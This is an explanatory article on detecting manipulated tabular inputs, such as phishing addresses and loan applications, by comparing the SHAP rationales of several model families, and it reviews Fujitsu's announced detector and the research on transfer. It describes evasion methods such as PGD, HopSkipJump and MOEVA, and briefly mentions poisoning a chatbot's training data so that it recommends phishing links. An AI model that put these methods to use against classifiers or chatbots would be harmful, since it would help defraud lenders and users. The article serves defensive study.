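# Detecting manipulated tabular data by comparing the rationales of different AI models

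## The defence and the ideas it rests on

Phishing sites imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords, and one way to catch them is to examine the web address before anybody opens the page. A program converts the address into a row of numbers, and a trained model classifies the row as phishing or harmless. The rows in ISCX-URL2016, a public dataset that the benchmark *TabularBench* (2024) uses, record the length of the address, its port, counts of strings such as "www" and "&", and whether a brand name appears in the domain, the subdomain or the path. Because attackers choose the address, they can shorten it, drop a "www", move the brand name from the subdomain to the path, and keep adjusting it until the model classifies it as harmless, all without changing how the page steals passwords.

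A tabular classifier is a model that assigns a class to a row of named features. An adversarial example is a row that somebody has deliberately altered so that the trained model gives the wrong class. One proposed defence runs each row through several classifiers from different model families, which divide up the space of possible rows in different ways. A linear model adds up weighted features and draws one flat boundary. A tree ensemble combines many chains of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the address is longer than 60 characters. A neural network uses layers of simple functions to form a boundary that can bend. The defence then compares the models' rationales and raises an alarm when they diverge. These rationales are lists of signed numbers, rather than written explanations, and they measure how much each feature pushed a model towards or away from its predicted class.

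### Evasion, as opposed to poisoning

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training data so that the model learns the wrong thing.

The distinction affects which attacks a comparison between models can catch. An evasion attack leaves the models intact, so a second model that the attacker did not target may still classify the row correctly. After a poisoning attack, every model trained on the corrupted table may have learned the same error, and their rationales could agree on it. The distinction is less clear for a tabular foundation model, a recent kind of classifier that receives labelled example rows as context when it makes a prediction. An attacker can corrupt those examples without altering the model's original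 training. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats this context poisoning and evasion as separate attacks.

NIST describes black-box evasion attacks that use only the model's answers. HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, needs only the final class, and follows the boundary between "accept" and "reject" by submitting one altered input after another. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

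Criminals may not optimise their inputs against a model at all. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing detector that analysed images of web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimising against a model. The study covered images and verdicts, not tables or rationales, and the examples came only from the uncertain cases. It still raises doubts about a defence that relies on the attacker having tuned an input against one particular type of model.

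### What an attacker can do to a table

All the pixels in an image are the same kind of data, and a small change to any of them leaves a valid picture. In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020), a paper from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, Mathov, Levy and colleagues describe how tables differ. A row mixes categories, ranks and real numbers on very different scales, often with missing values. The attacker cannot change some of these values. The features also constrain one another, so changing one can make another impossible.

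*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) describes a loan applicant who raises the stated income just enough to turn a rejection into an approval. Income is easier to misstate than credit history, which the lender gets from another source. In loan data from the Lending Club platform, *TabularBench* treats 19 features as immutable because the platform controls them. The new income must also be consistent with the rest of the application. If the application includes a debt-to-income ratio, for example, that ratio must fall when the income rises.

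Mathov and colleagues put both requirements into one condition. Write $x$ for the original row, $x^*$ for the altered one, $y$ for the true class, $I$ for the set of immutable features and $\epsilon$ for a small threshold. The altered row is valid if

$$P(X = x^* \mid y) > \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad x^*_i = x_i \ \text{ for every } i \in I.$$

The left half requires the altered row to be reasonably likely among real rows of its class. A row that lists two and a half children fails this condition. A row whose year of death precedes its year of birth also fails, even though each year is plausible on its own. The right half requires the immutable features to stay unchanged.

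Nobody knows that probability exactly, so researchers often write explicit rules instead. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) lists 14 rules for the phishing data. For example, the hostname cannot be longer than the whole address, and a row with at least one "http" must have at least one slash. A real phisher's features satisfy these rules automatically because they come from an existing address, but a researcher who edits the numbers directly can easily produce a row that no address could generate.

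*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) gives a rather extreme example of an attack that produces invalid rows. Its network traffic records have a categorical feature, State, which can take only one value per record. The original HopSkipJumpAttack, designed for images, filled the State columns with numbers as high as 247,739, while a constrained version kept the categories valid. Any range check would reject the first kind of row without comparing several models, so success on such rows is little evidence that a detector works. The problem persists. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* acknowledges that its tests let the attacker change every feature, and recommends that future tests enforce rules on types, ranges and mutability.

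Constraints do not make tables safe, though. Mathov and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on credit-default data and flipped its prediction for 98.2% of 500 test rows, changing an average of 2.27 of the 52 features. Counting changed features makes more sense for tables than measuring distance, because features such as income and number of children have no common scale. Their software kept each feature within its legal values but did not guarantee that the combination was plausible, so close inspection might expose some of the altered rows. In *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense* (2018), Renard, Laugel and colleagues made an even smaller change. They used a random forest of 200 trees as the automated lender, and it approved one applicant after they changed the stated age from 47 to 46.

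Renard and colleagues also explain why such a row is hard to catch. A person can see that a doctored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a lender cannot tell from a loan application whether the applicant will default, because that lies in the future. The defender therefore cannot check the verdict against a true answer and has to look for signs of manipulation elsewhere, such as in the rationale.

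### A rationale as a list of numbers

Such a rationale is called a feature attribution. It consists of one signed number per feature for a single prediction, positive if the feature raised the model's score and negative if it lowered it. Fujitsu has not said how it computes its rationales, but a common method, which is also convenient for comparing models, is based on the Shapley value from game theory.

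Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To work out what one employee contributes, compare the profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, then take a weighted average of the differences. For a classifier, the features are the employees and the model's score is the profit:

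$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $D$ is the set of all features and $d is their number. The sum runs over every group $S$ of features that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the size of the group. $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present, so the square bracket is the change in score when feature $i$ is added to them. The fraction weights that change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ would come before $i$ if all the features were added one by one in random order.

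Most classifiers cannot take a row with missing values, so "present" and "absent" need a definition. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines $v(S)$ as the model's average score given the known values in $S$. Lundberg and Lee named the resulting attributions SHAP, which now also refers to a group of methods that compute or estimate them. For each row, the SHAP values and a base value sum exactly to the model's score, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

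For a linear model with independent features the formula collapses into something anyone can check by hand. Let the score be $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$. If the features are independent, knowing some of them tells nothing about the others, so each absent feature simply takes its mean $E[x_j]$:

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j E[x_j]$$

When feature $i$ joins the group, one term changes from $w_i E[x_i]$ to $w_i x_i$ and everything else cancels. The square bracket therefore equals $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$ for every group $S$. The weights sum to one (each of the $d$ possible group sizes accounts for $1/d$ of the total), which leaves

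$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i]),$$

or weight times the value minus its mean. Lundberg and Lee give this result too, although they print $b$ as the base value; for the sum to come out right, the base value has to be the mean score, $b + \sum_j w_j E[x_j]$.

Suppose a lender uses a linear model and approves any applicant who scores above zero. The mean score is 0.3. Income has a mean of $50,000 and a weight of 0.04 per $1,000, debt has a mean of $20,000 and a weight of −0.05 per $1,000, and time in the current job has a mean of five years and a weight of 0.1 per year. An applicant earns $40,000, owes $26,000 and has held the same job for six years.

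| Feature | Attribution with true income (40) | Attribution with stated income (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Debt | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Years in job | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Score (mean 0.3 plus the attributions) | −0.3, reject | +0.1, approve |

Nothing in the right-hand column looks odd, since many honest applicants earn 50 thousand. A tree ensemble or a neural network given the same false income might well approve the loan for much the same reasons. A plausible lie like this misleads every model at once, so comparing their rationales does not protect against it. The defence can at best catch rows that exploit a peculiarity of one model. For plausible lies, the remedy proposed by Renard and colleagues seems better, which is to find the features that matter most to the verdict and ask the applicant for proof of them.

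Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, which complicates comparing models. The sum runs over every subset of the other features, so a brute-force calculation for 20 features needs the model's score on about a million subsets. In practice people use estimates, and Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms for producing them. Some work with any model but sample randomly, so they can give slightly different answers on different runs. Others are much faster, but each works with only one type of model, such as linear models, trees or neural networks.

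The other is the treatment of absent features. Some methods fill the gaps from a fixed baseline row instead of averages, and the choice of baseline can then strongly affect the result. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses gender. With male coded as 0 and a baseline of all zeros, a man's gender receives an attribution of zero. In an otherwise equivalent model that codes male as 1, it receives −10, even though the two models give everyone identical scores. Comparing their rationales would show a disagreement unrelated to an attack, which is a good reason to use the same rule for absent features in every model.

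### What Fujitsu announced

On 26 September 2023 Fujitsu (2023) announced two technologies for making chatbots more trustworthy. One detects hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. The other detects phishing addresses in a chatbot's answers and draws on a technique that Fujitsu developed with Ben-Gurion University at their joint laboratory there. Yuval Elovici, the professor quoted in the announcement, also co-wrote the papers by Mathov and colleagues and by Itzhakev and colleagues.

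Fujitsu says the technique relies on "the tendency that hostile entities often attack a single type of AI model". It processes the input with various models and finds malicious data by evaluating "the difference in rationale for the judgment result". Fujitsu says the technology can also prevent general attacks on AI models that use tabular data, so other services could use it.

The announcement describes the threat as poisoning, in which an attacker plants phishing addresses in a chatbot's training data and the chatbot later recommends them to users. Comparing rationales protects against evasion, in which the attacker also designs the address to get past the filter that checks the chatbot's answers. It does nothing about the poisoning itself.

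An outsider would need two numbers to judge how well the filter works. The detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest inputs that raise one, where "honest" means that nobody altered the input to fool a model. Neither number is enough alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate also has to be much lower than most people would expect. Suppose one address in a thousand is manipulated, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of a million addresses, it correctly flags 950 and wrongly flags 9,990, so more than nine in ten alarms are false.

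Fujitsu published neither rate for the phishing technology, and it did not name the dataset, the types of model, the method for computing rationales or the threshold at which a difference counts as suspicious. The only performance figure in the announcement, an improvement of about 22% over methods such as SelfCheckGPT, is for the hallucination detector. It refers to AUC-ROC, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold changes; guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Fujitsu gives no source for its claim that attackers "often" target a single type of model, or for extending the technology to tabular data in general.

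Fujitsu's later documents fill few of these gaps. On 21 December, Fujitsu (2023) described the phishing technology again, still without performance figures, and wrote that it would "soon be available" in its AI platform. Fujitsu had originally promised it from October. The Japanese manual for its chat application, *対話型生成 AI ユーザーマニュアル* (2023), dates the addition of phishing detection to 15 December. According to Fujitsu's help page *Phishing URL Detection Feature*, the application marks a suspicious address with an exclamation mark and prevents users from clicking on the address. Users can also move a flagged address to a list of safe ones, so Fujitsu evidently expected some false alarms.

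A July 2025 slide in Kojima (2025), *生成AI時代の新たなリスクに対応する“AIトラストとセキュリティ”技術*, a presentation by a Fujitsu research director on AI trust and security, describes the phishing detector as using differences in the *judgements* of several models and does not mention rationales. This may be shorthand, or the product may compare only judgements. That would be a simpler and coarser check, because two models can reach the same judgement for quite different reasons.

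### The defence in four steps

Many designs fit Fujitsu's description, including the closest peer-reviewed method, which Kapri and colleagues published in 2025. The general procedure is as follows.

1. **Classify the row with several models.** The defender trains models from different families on the same task, say a linear model, a tree ensemble and a neural network, and gives each of them the incoming row. The scheme depends on the families differing enough that a row built to fool one of them does not transfer, that is, does not fool the others too.
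2. **Compute a rationale for each verdict.** With SHAP, each model yields a list of signed numbers, one per feature, in the same order. The defender has to put the lists on a common scale, since one model may output a probability and another an unbounded score.
3. **Measure the disagreement.** Some formula turns the lists into a single number. It might compare the sizes of the attributions, or only which features rank highest, and the choice affects which attacks show up.
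4. **Accept or flag.** If the number stays below a threshold, the system accepts the verdict of its main model. Above the threshold it raises an alarm, and a person checks the application or the software disables the link. The defender sets the threshold by looking at how much the models disagree about honest rows. A lower threshold catches more attacks and also stops more honest applicants.

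## Why an attack on one type of model may fail on another

In its account of the defence, Fujitsu claims that attackers tend to aim at a single type of model, and that a row built to fool one type often fails to fool the others.

Whether attackers target one type of model is a separate question from whether their manipulated rows also fool other types. If attackers always targeted a neural network but their rows also fooled every tree ensemble, the models' verdicts would agree, and the defence would depend entirely on the models having different reasons for the same mistake. If manipulated rows rarely transfer between types, comparing models could catch even attackers who know nothing about model types, as long as they tuned the row against one model.

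### Which model attackers aim at

Fujitsu gave no evidence for its claim about how attackers behave, and studies of transfer cannot supply it, because in those studies the researchers carry out the attacks themselves. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has obtained the training data but does not know the type of model. Mathov and colleagues also assume access to the training data, and they expect the target to be a tree-based model, since these are the models most associated with tables. Settling the question would require records of real attacks that show which models the attackers tested their rows on, and no such records seem to be public.

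Mathov and colleagues note that researchers' most prominent attack methods target neural networks, largely because those methods need a gradient and neural networks have one. Criminals may not target neural networks in particular. Those in the phishing study that NIST describes did not optimise against any model.

The claim could still be true simply because a lender usually shows applicants one verdict, from one model. Somebody who keeps adjusting an application until the verdict changes is attacking that model, whatever its type. The claim would then be true of most attackers who work by trial and error, but only while the verdict they see comes from a single model.

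### Slopes and steps

The usual explanation of whether an attack transfers between models starts with the decision boundary, the line or surface where a model's classification changes. A neural network's score changes continuously with its inputs, so its boundary can slope and bend, and a small change to almost any feature moves the score a little. Each split in a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the tree's boundary runs parallel to the axes, like a staircase, and its score stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold. Adding up many trees in an ensemble makes the steps smaller and more numerous but doesn't remove them.

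A small example shows why this matters. Take the lender whose linear model approves any score above zero, and the applicant with an income of $40,000, a debt of $26,000 and six years in the job, who scores −0.3. DeepFool, one of the attacks that He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, tested on tabular classifiers, looks for the shortest step across the boundary. For a linear model with score $f(x)$ and weights $w$, that step is

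$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The lender's weights are 0.04 for income, −0.05 for debt (both in thousands of dollars) and 0.1 for years in the job, so the sum is 0.0141 and the fraction, with its minus sign, comes to about 21.3. Multiplying each weight by 21.3 gives about $850 more income, $1,060 less debt and 2.1 more years. This step ends exactly on the boundary, so the attacker goes slightly further. (The formula treats a thousand dollars and a year as equal distances, which is arbitrary, but another scale would also spread the change over all three features.)

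Now suppose the defender adds a decision tree that approves anyone who earns more than $45,000, and approves other applicants only if they owe less than $15,000.

| Altered application | Linear model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Income $40,900, debt $24,900, 8.2 years in job | +0.01, approve | reject |
| Income $45,100, rest unchanged | −0.10, reject | approve |
| Income $50,000, rest unchanged | +0.10, approve | approve |

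The first application crosses the linear model's boundary by the shortest route but crosses none of the tree's thresholds. The second just crosses one of the tree's thresholds, but the linear model would require an income above $47,500. Neither attack therefore transfers to the other model. The third makes a larger false change to a feature that both models rely on, and it succeeds against both.

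Real ensembles are harder to reason about than this tree. Ensembles with hundreds of trees have thresholds almost everywhere, and a small change to many features can cross dozens of them at once. The output can also change sharply at a single step, as when a random forest approved an applicant after Renard and colleagues lowered the stated age by one year. The shapes explain why transfer can fail but don't predict how often it will.

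### How the search ties a row to one model

Gradient-based attacks use the slope of the model's error. For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the error grows as that feature increases. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeats the following step:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\Bigl(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^{(t)}), y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the row after $t$ steps, $\ell$ is the error of model $f$ when the true class is $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and Proj pulls the row back if it has moved further than the limit $\epsilon$ from the original. The model affects this formula only through the gradient, which determines the direction of every step. A second model with different weights has a different gradient, so the same procedure would produce a different row.

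The procedure does not work directly on a tree ensemble, because the ensemble's score is flat between thresholds and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can instead train a neural surrogate, use it to build the altered row and hope that the row also fools the ensemble. Another option is to search for a row by querying the model repeatedly. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* describes one such method, MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that generates many altered rows, keeps the best and varies them again. The best rows are those that lower the model's probability for the true class, differ little from the original and obey the rules of the table. Since that probability comes from one model, the surviving rows are tailored to that model.

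Both kinds of search usually favor small changes, so they often produce a row that has barely crossed one model's boundary. A second model whose boundary lies slightly further away still classifies that row correctly. An attacker can aim for a wider margin. For example, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is included in TabAttackBench, has a setting for how confidently wrong the model must be, but He and colleagues left it at zero.

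He and colleagues ran five gradient-based attacks on four models: logistic regression (a linear model), a simple neural network and two transformers (neural networks that weigh the features against one another). On the eight datasets with only numerical features, the linear model was consistently the most vulnerable, and its failures often began abruptly at a particular $\epsilon$. On Adult, a census dataset with mostly categorical features, the transformers withstood larger changes than the other two models. Model type mattered less on a dataset about electricity prices, where every attack approached 100% success against three of the four models.

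The attacks also changed different features depending on the model they targeted. On COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, two of the attacks altered 52% of the columns that encode categories when targeting the linear model, but none when targeting neural networks. This looks encouraging for the defence because it suggests that an altered row carries traces of the model the attack targeted.

However, some of the traces come from invalid rows. COMPAS has eight categorical features spread over 50 columns, one column per category. Switching a feature to another category changes two columns, so a valid row can change at most 16 of the 50, or 32%. An average of 52% means that some rows break the encoding, which a simple validity check would catch. He and colleagues also left out tree ensembles, tested each row only on the model it was built for, and did not compare rationales. Their results therefore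 show how vulnerable the models are, but not whether attacks transfer between them.

### How often attacks transfer between families

The best support for the defence comes from Mathov and colleagues, who did measure transfer. They fooled a neural network on almost every credit-default row, using it as a surrogate, a model that imitates the attacker's real target. They then tried the altered rows on three tree-based models. Only 38.3% fooled gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. The rate was 35.9% for a random forest and 38.2% for a single decision tree. For records of intensive-care patients, the rates were 27.0%, 20.4% and 23.6%, in the same order.

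So most of the rows failed on a different family of models, as Fujitsu's second claim predicts. Mathov and colleagues still call these rates high, and for a lender they are, since a third of the false applications would get through. The rates also rose when the attacker knew more. In a second version of the attack, the researchers chose which features to change by their importance to the tree-based target instead of by the surrogate's gradient. Transfer rose to between 42% and 48% on the credit data, and the rate for the single tree on the hospital data rose from 23.6% to 60.5%.

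Meskini and colleagues at the University of Málaga tested more targets, and their results are much less favourable to the defence. Their models are anomaly detectors, which classify each row as normal or anomalous, and the attacker wants an anomaly to pass as normal. One of their two datasets describes electric vehicle charging sessions with six features, including energy used, fee and duration. Earlier researchers created its anomalies by randomly altering 20% of the rows. The other dataset has 11 features from the sensors and controls of a test installation that imitates a chip-making clean room.

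All the attacks were built using one small neural network trained on the same data, so the results don't cover rows built to attack tree models. The targets were four tree ensembles and two neural networks, labeled MLP and DNN. The attacker could change only continuous features and had to keep their values within valid ranges. The table shows the percentage of anomalies each target caught before and after an attack with a version of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next, with $\epsilon$ at 0.31.

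| Target | Charging, no attack | Charging, attacked | Clean room, no attack | Clean room, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (trees) | 92.1 | 68.5 | 97.8 | 85.1 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 89.2 | 65.5 | 96.3 | 85.1 |
| Random forest (trees) | 91.0 | 67.7 | 95.5 | 84.3 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 90.8 | 68.0 | 97.0 | 81.3 |
| MLP (neural) | 92.7 | 77.6 | 58.2 | 56.0 |
| DNN (neural) | 72.5 | 60.0 | 47.8 | 47.0 |

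On the charging data, the tree ensembles lost 23 or 24 percentage points and the neural networks lost between 12 and 15, although the attacker had built every row using a neural network. If belonging to a different family protected a model, the tree ensembles should have lost less. Meskini and colleagues suggest that the trees' decision boundaries are more sensitive to small changes. The clean-room results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because the two neural networks caught only about half of the anomalies before the attack, so their scores had little room to fall.

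The attack's success depends heavily on the size of the change, $\epsilon$. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the attack had almost no effect on the charging data, and at 0.11 CatBoost still caught 83.5% of the anomalies. Success also depends on the attack method. PGD without momentum did about as well as the version in the table, and a third method, designed to work on slightly shifted copies of an image, was only a little weaker. Against a fourth, which adds random variations to the input, CatBoost caught 87.7% of the anomalies even at an $\epsilon$ of 0.31.

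The paper also reports much lower "attack success rates", such as 4.7% for CatBoost at 0.31, where its own formula gives about 30%. The reported rates seem to divide the missed anomalies by all rows instead of by the anomalies, so the percentages in the table above are safer to use.

These percentages do not show whether the same rows fooled both models, which matters most for a comparison. At 0.31, CatBoost missed 31.5% of the charging anomalies and the MLP missed 22.4%. If every row that fooled the MLP also fooled CatBoost, the MLP would have caught only 9.1 of those 31.5 points, or 29% of what CatBoost missed. If no row fooled both, the MLP would have caught everything CatBoost missed. The true share could be anywhere between 29% and 100%, and a second model that catches 29% is much less useful than one that catches nearly all. Meskini and colleagues also do not report how often the attacks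 fooled the surrogate, so a row that CatBoost caught may have failed to transfer or may never have worked on the surrogate.

Attackers can also use tabular foundation models to build manipulated rows. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which learn from large numbers of synthetic tables. Rows built on these models also fooled other types of model, and again fooled tree-based ones (random forests and XGBoost) more than conventional neural networks. An attacker needs relatively little data to use a foundation model as a surrogate, and the resulting attacks were sometimes stronger than those built on a model trained for the task.

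The foundation models were also vulnerable. Under the study's strongest attack, which tries gradient steps first and then MOEVA, TabPFNv2 classified only 8.5% of the attacked Lending Club rows correctly and TabICL 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised network. The attack was allowed to make large changes, with a limit of $\epsilon$ = 0.5.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets and finds that TabPFN scores higher on average under all eight manipulations tested. These appear to be poisoning and transformations of whole features, so the result is only weak evidence about evasion. Still, the most damaging manipulation lowered the two models' mean scores by similar amounts, 0.098 for TabPFN and 0.091 for XGBoost.

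Decision trees have long been known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples built on other types of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used images of handwritten digits to build adversarial examples on several types of model, then tested each set on the others. Decision trees were the most vulnerable, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of the examples depending on which model they were built on, and the neural network was the most resilient. Examples built on logistic regression also fooled an ensemble of different models 44% of the time.

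### When every model makes the same mistake

Nobody has a settled explanation for why attacks transfer between models. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) calls the reasons unknown but cites a suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that the vulnerability comes from the dataset more than from the model. On this view, the training data contain patterns that predict the class but that a small change can reverse. Any model that learns the data well will pick up these patterns, whatever the shape of its boundary, so a row that exploits them will fool several types of model.

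*Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives the strongest tabular evidence for this view. The paper proposes explaining a loan decision by attacking a neural network, under constraints, to find changes to the application that would reverse the decision. It then tests whether the same changes would reverse the decision of a random forest of 100 trees trained on the same data. Among applications on which the two models had originally agreed, 86.1% of the changes also worked on the forest, and at least one change worked for 95.2% of the applications, averaged over 100 repetitions.

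Mathov and colleagues also transferred attacks from a neural network to a random forest on loan data, and found 35.9%. The two studies differ in their datasets, their attacks and the rows they count, any of which could explain the gap. Results this far apart do not seem to justify a general claim that attacks on tables "often" fail on other model families, so a defender has to measure transfer on the system in question.

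Manipulation may be harder to detect by comparing models when there are only two classes, as is common in lending and phishing. The 2020 survey describes work by Liu and colleagues (2017), who found that adversarial examples easily cause some error in a second model, but rarely the particular error the attacker wanted. When there are many classes, two fooled models may therefore give different wrong answers, which a comparison can detect. A loan application has only one wrong answer, so two fooled models would agree.

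Some alterations should transfer simply because, like the stated income of $50,000, they change something the models are right to use. For example, a phishing filter might use a domain's age because criminals often register new domains. If a phisher buys a ten-year-old domain, a linear model, a tree ensemble and a neural network would all give it a lower risk score, and the domain's age would appear as a reason in each rationale.

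Making these changes is harder than adjusting a row until it gets past one model. Old domains cost money, and a lender can ask for payslips. If the defence blocks the easy alterations, attackers have to attempt the harder ones, which might be reason enough to use it even though it cannot stop every attack.

### Choosing the second model

From the argument so far, one would choose a second model that differs from the first as much as possible. A study of images from August 2026 found nearly the opposite. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run two models on each picture from a car's camera. One draws a box around every object, and the other marks its outline. An object counts as consistent if the box and the outline overlap sufficiently and carry the same label. If $M$ objects match, and the models report $N_{\text{det}}$ boxes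 and $N_{\text{seg}}$ outlines, the consistency score is

$$C = \frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}} + C_{\text{seg}}}, \qquad C_{\text{det}} = \frac{M}{N_{\text{det}}}, \quad C_{\text{seg}} = \frac{M}{N_{\text{seg}}}.$$

For example, $C$ is about 0.67 when there are ten boxes, eight outlines and six matches. The detector raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

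The researchers paired each of six box models with each of five outline models, making 30 pairs, and attacked each model separately with PGD on 1,000 images. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and most were above 0.95. The pairs with the highest AUC, 0.999, had similar architectures and the same type of backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features.

Attacks also transferred best between similar models. One attack cut the accuracy score of the box model it targeted from 30.2 to 0.18, and that of an outline model with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. The score of a box model with a different backbone fell only from 31.8 to 17.0. The comparison worked best on similar models because they agreed closely on clean images, while on attacked images both reported false objects that differed in number, label and size.

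This result may well not carry over to tables. Each vision model returns a list of objects, so two fooled models can be wrong in many different ways, while two fooled loan classifiers both approve the loan. Comparing rationales restores some of this detail. On the phishing dataset, each model produces 63 attributions, one per feature, and these could differ even when the verdicts agree. But the image attack directly corrupts the lists that the detector compares, whereas an attack on a tabular classifier is designed to change the verdict and need not make the two rationales differ. Two gradient-boosted ensembles trained on the same rows might rely on the same features before and after the attack. The vision models also perform different tasks, while a lender's two models would perform the same one. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit leave open whether their advice holds for other pairs of vision tasks.

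A good pair of models has to agree on honest inputs as well as disagree on manipulated ones, and this part of the finding does apply to tables. The accuracies in TabAttackBench show how this requirement can rule out a pair. On the electricity data, logistic regression classified 66.1% of the honest rows correctly and the better of the two transformers 77.1%. The two models must therefore have disagreed on at least 11% of the honest rows, because the transformer was right on at least that many that the linear model got wrong. On Adult, the linear model and the simple neural network were both about 83% accurate, so their accuracies don't rule out that pair.

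If a defender's main model is a tree ensemble, the most reasonable partner seems to be a conventional neural network of similar accuracy. Neural networks lost less performance than trees in the Málaga charging data, and rows built on foundation models also affected them less. The choice of network matters too. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) compared three neural architectures and found TabTransformer the most robust against transferred attacks. A tabular foundation model needs little training, but it would be a poor partner for trees if an attacker can use it to build rows that fool both.

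All of this advice is based on attacks that started from neural networks. An attacker who queries a lender's tree ensemble builds rows to fool trees, and the tabular results above provide very little evidence of how often such rows also fool a neural network. The defender can find out by attacking the main model and running the rows that succeed through each candidate. If a candidate misclassifies two thirds of them, comparing verdicts can catch at most the remaining third. Catching more depends on whether the rationales differ when the verdicts are the same.

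## How the rationales are compared

Comparing two rationales means reducing two lists of numbers to a single figure, and that figure means something only if both lists measure the same thing. For one row and two models, the computation runs as follows:

1. Put both models' scores on the same scale, either probability or log-odds.
2. Compute both lists of attributions with the same background rows, giving each categorical feature a single attribution however many columns encode it.
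3. Divide each list by its length as a vector, so that only its direction remains.
4. Calculate how similar the two lists are.
5. Raise an alarm if the similarity is below a threshold set beforehand on honest rows.

A defender who skips one of the first three steps can find a disagreement between two models that behave identically.

### Making the lists comparable

A classifier can report its score as a probability $p$ or as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero when $p$ is 50% and have no upper or lower limit. The same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while raising them from 5 to 6 raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

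By default, the standard software, the SHAP library, explains XGBoost and LightGBM models in log-odds but scikit-learn's random forests in probabilities, according to its documentation. A defender who keeps these settings therefore gets a mixture of units. SHAP also returns the forest's attributions twice, once per class. With two classes, the lists contain the same values with opposite signs, because whatever raises the probability of "phishing" lowers the probability of "harmless" by the same amount. Picking the wrong list reverses every sign, so two models that agree perfectly appear to disagree completely.

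Adding up each list is a quick way to find such mistakes, because the attributions and the base value must sum to the model's score. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) shows a score of −6.75 for whether one person earns more than $50,000. A probability can't be negative, so the score must be in log-odds, and it corresponds to a probability of about 0.1%.

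The choice of scale can change the rationale for the same model. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, explained one logistic regression in both log-odds and probabilities, using a million simulated rows with two independent features. When the features varied moderately, the two explanations disagreed on sign in 6% to 11% of the rows, and on which feature mattered most in 4% to 6%. When the features varied very little, the disagreement almost vanished, because a short stretch of the curve linking the two scales is nearly straight.

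Converting finished attributions from one scale to the other doesn't solve this, because Shapley values depend on averages, which don't convert directly. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers a score whose log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average log-odds are 2, but the corresponding probabilities, 50% and 98.2%, average 74.1%, which is only 1.05 in log-odds. The defender therefore has to choose the scale before computing the attributions.

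Log-odds seem the better choice when every model can supply them, since they separate scores that probabilities squeeze together near 0 and 1. But a random forest can output a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the log-odds infinite, so a defence that includes a forest has to cap those scores or use probabilities throughout. Kumar and Chandran recommend a third option for a lender, explaining the accept-or-reject decision itself. Those attributions jump at the decision boundary, and many altered rows end up just across it. I expect this option to work poorly for a detector because honest applicants near the boundary would get erratic rationales too.

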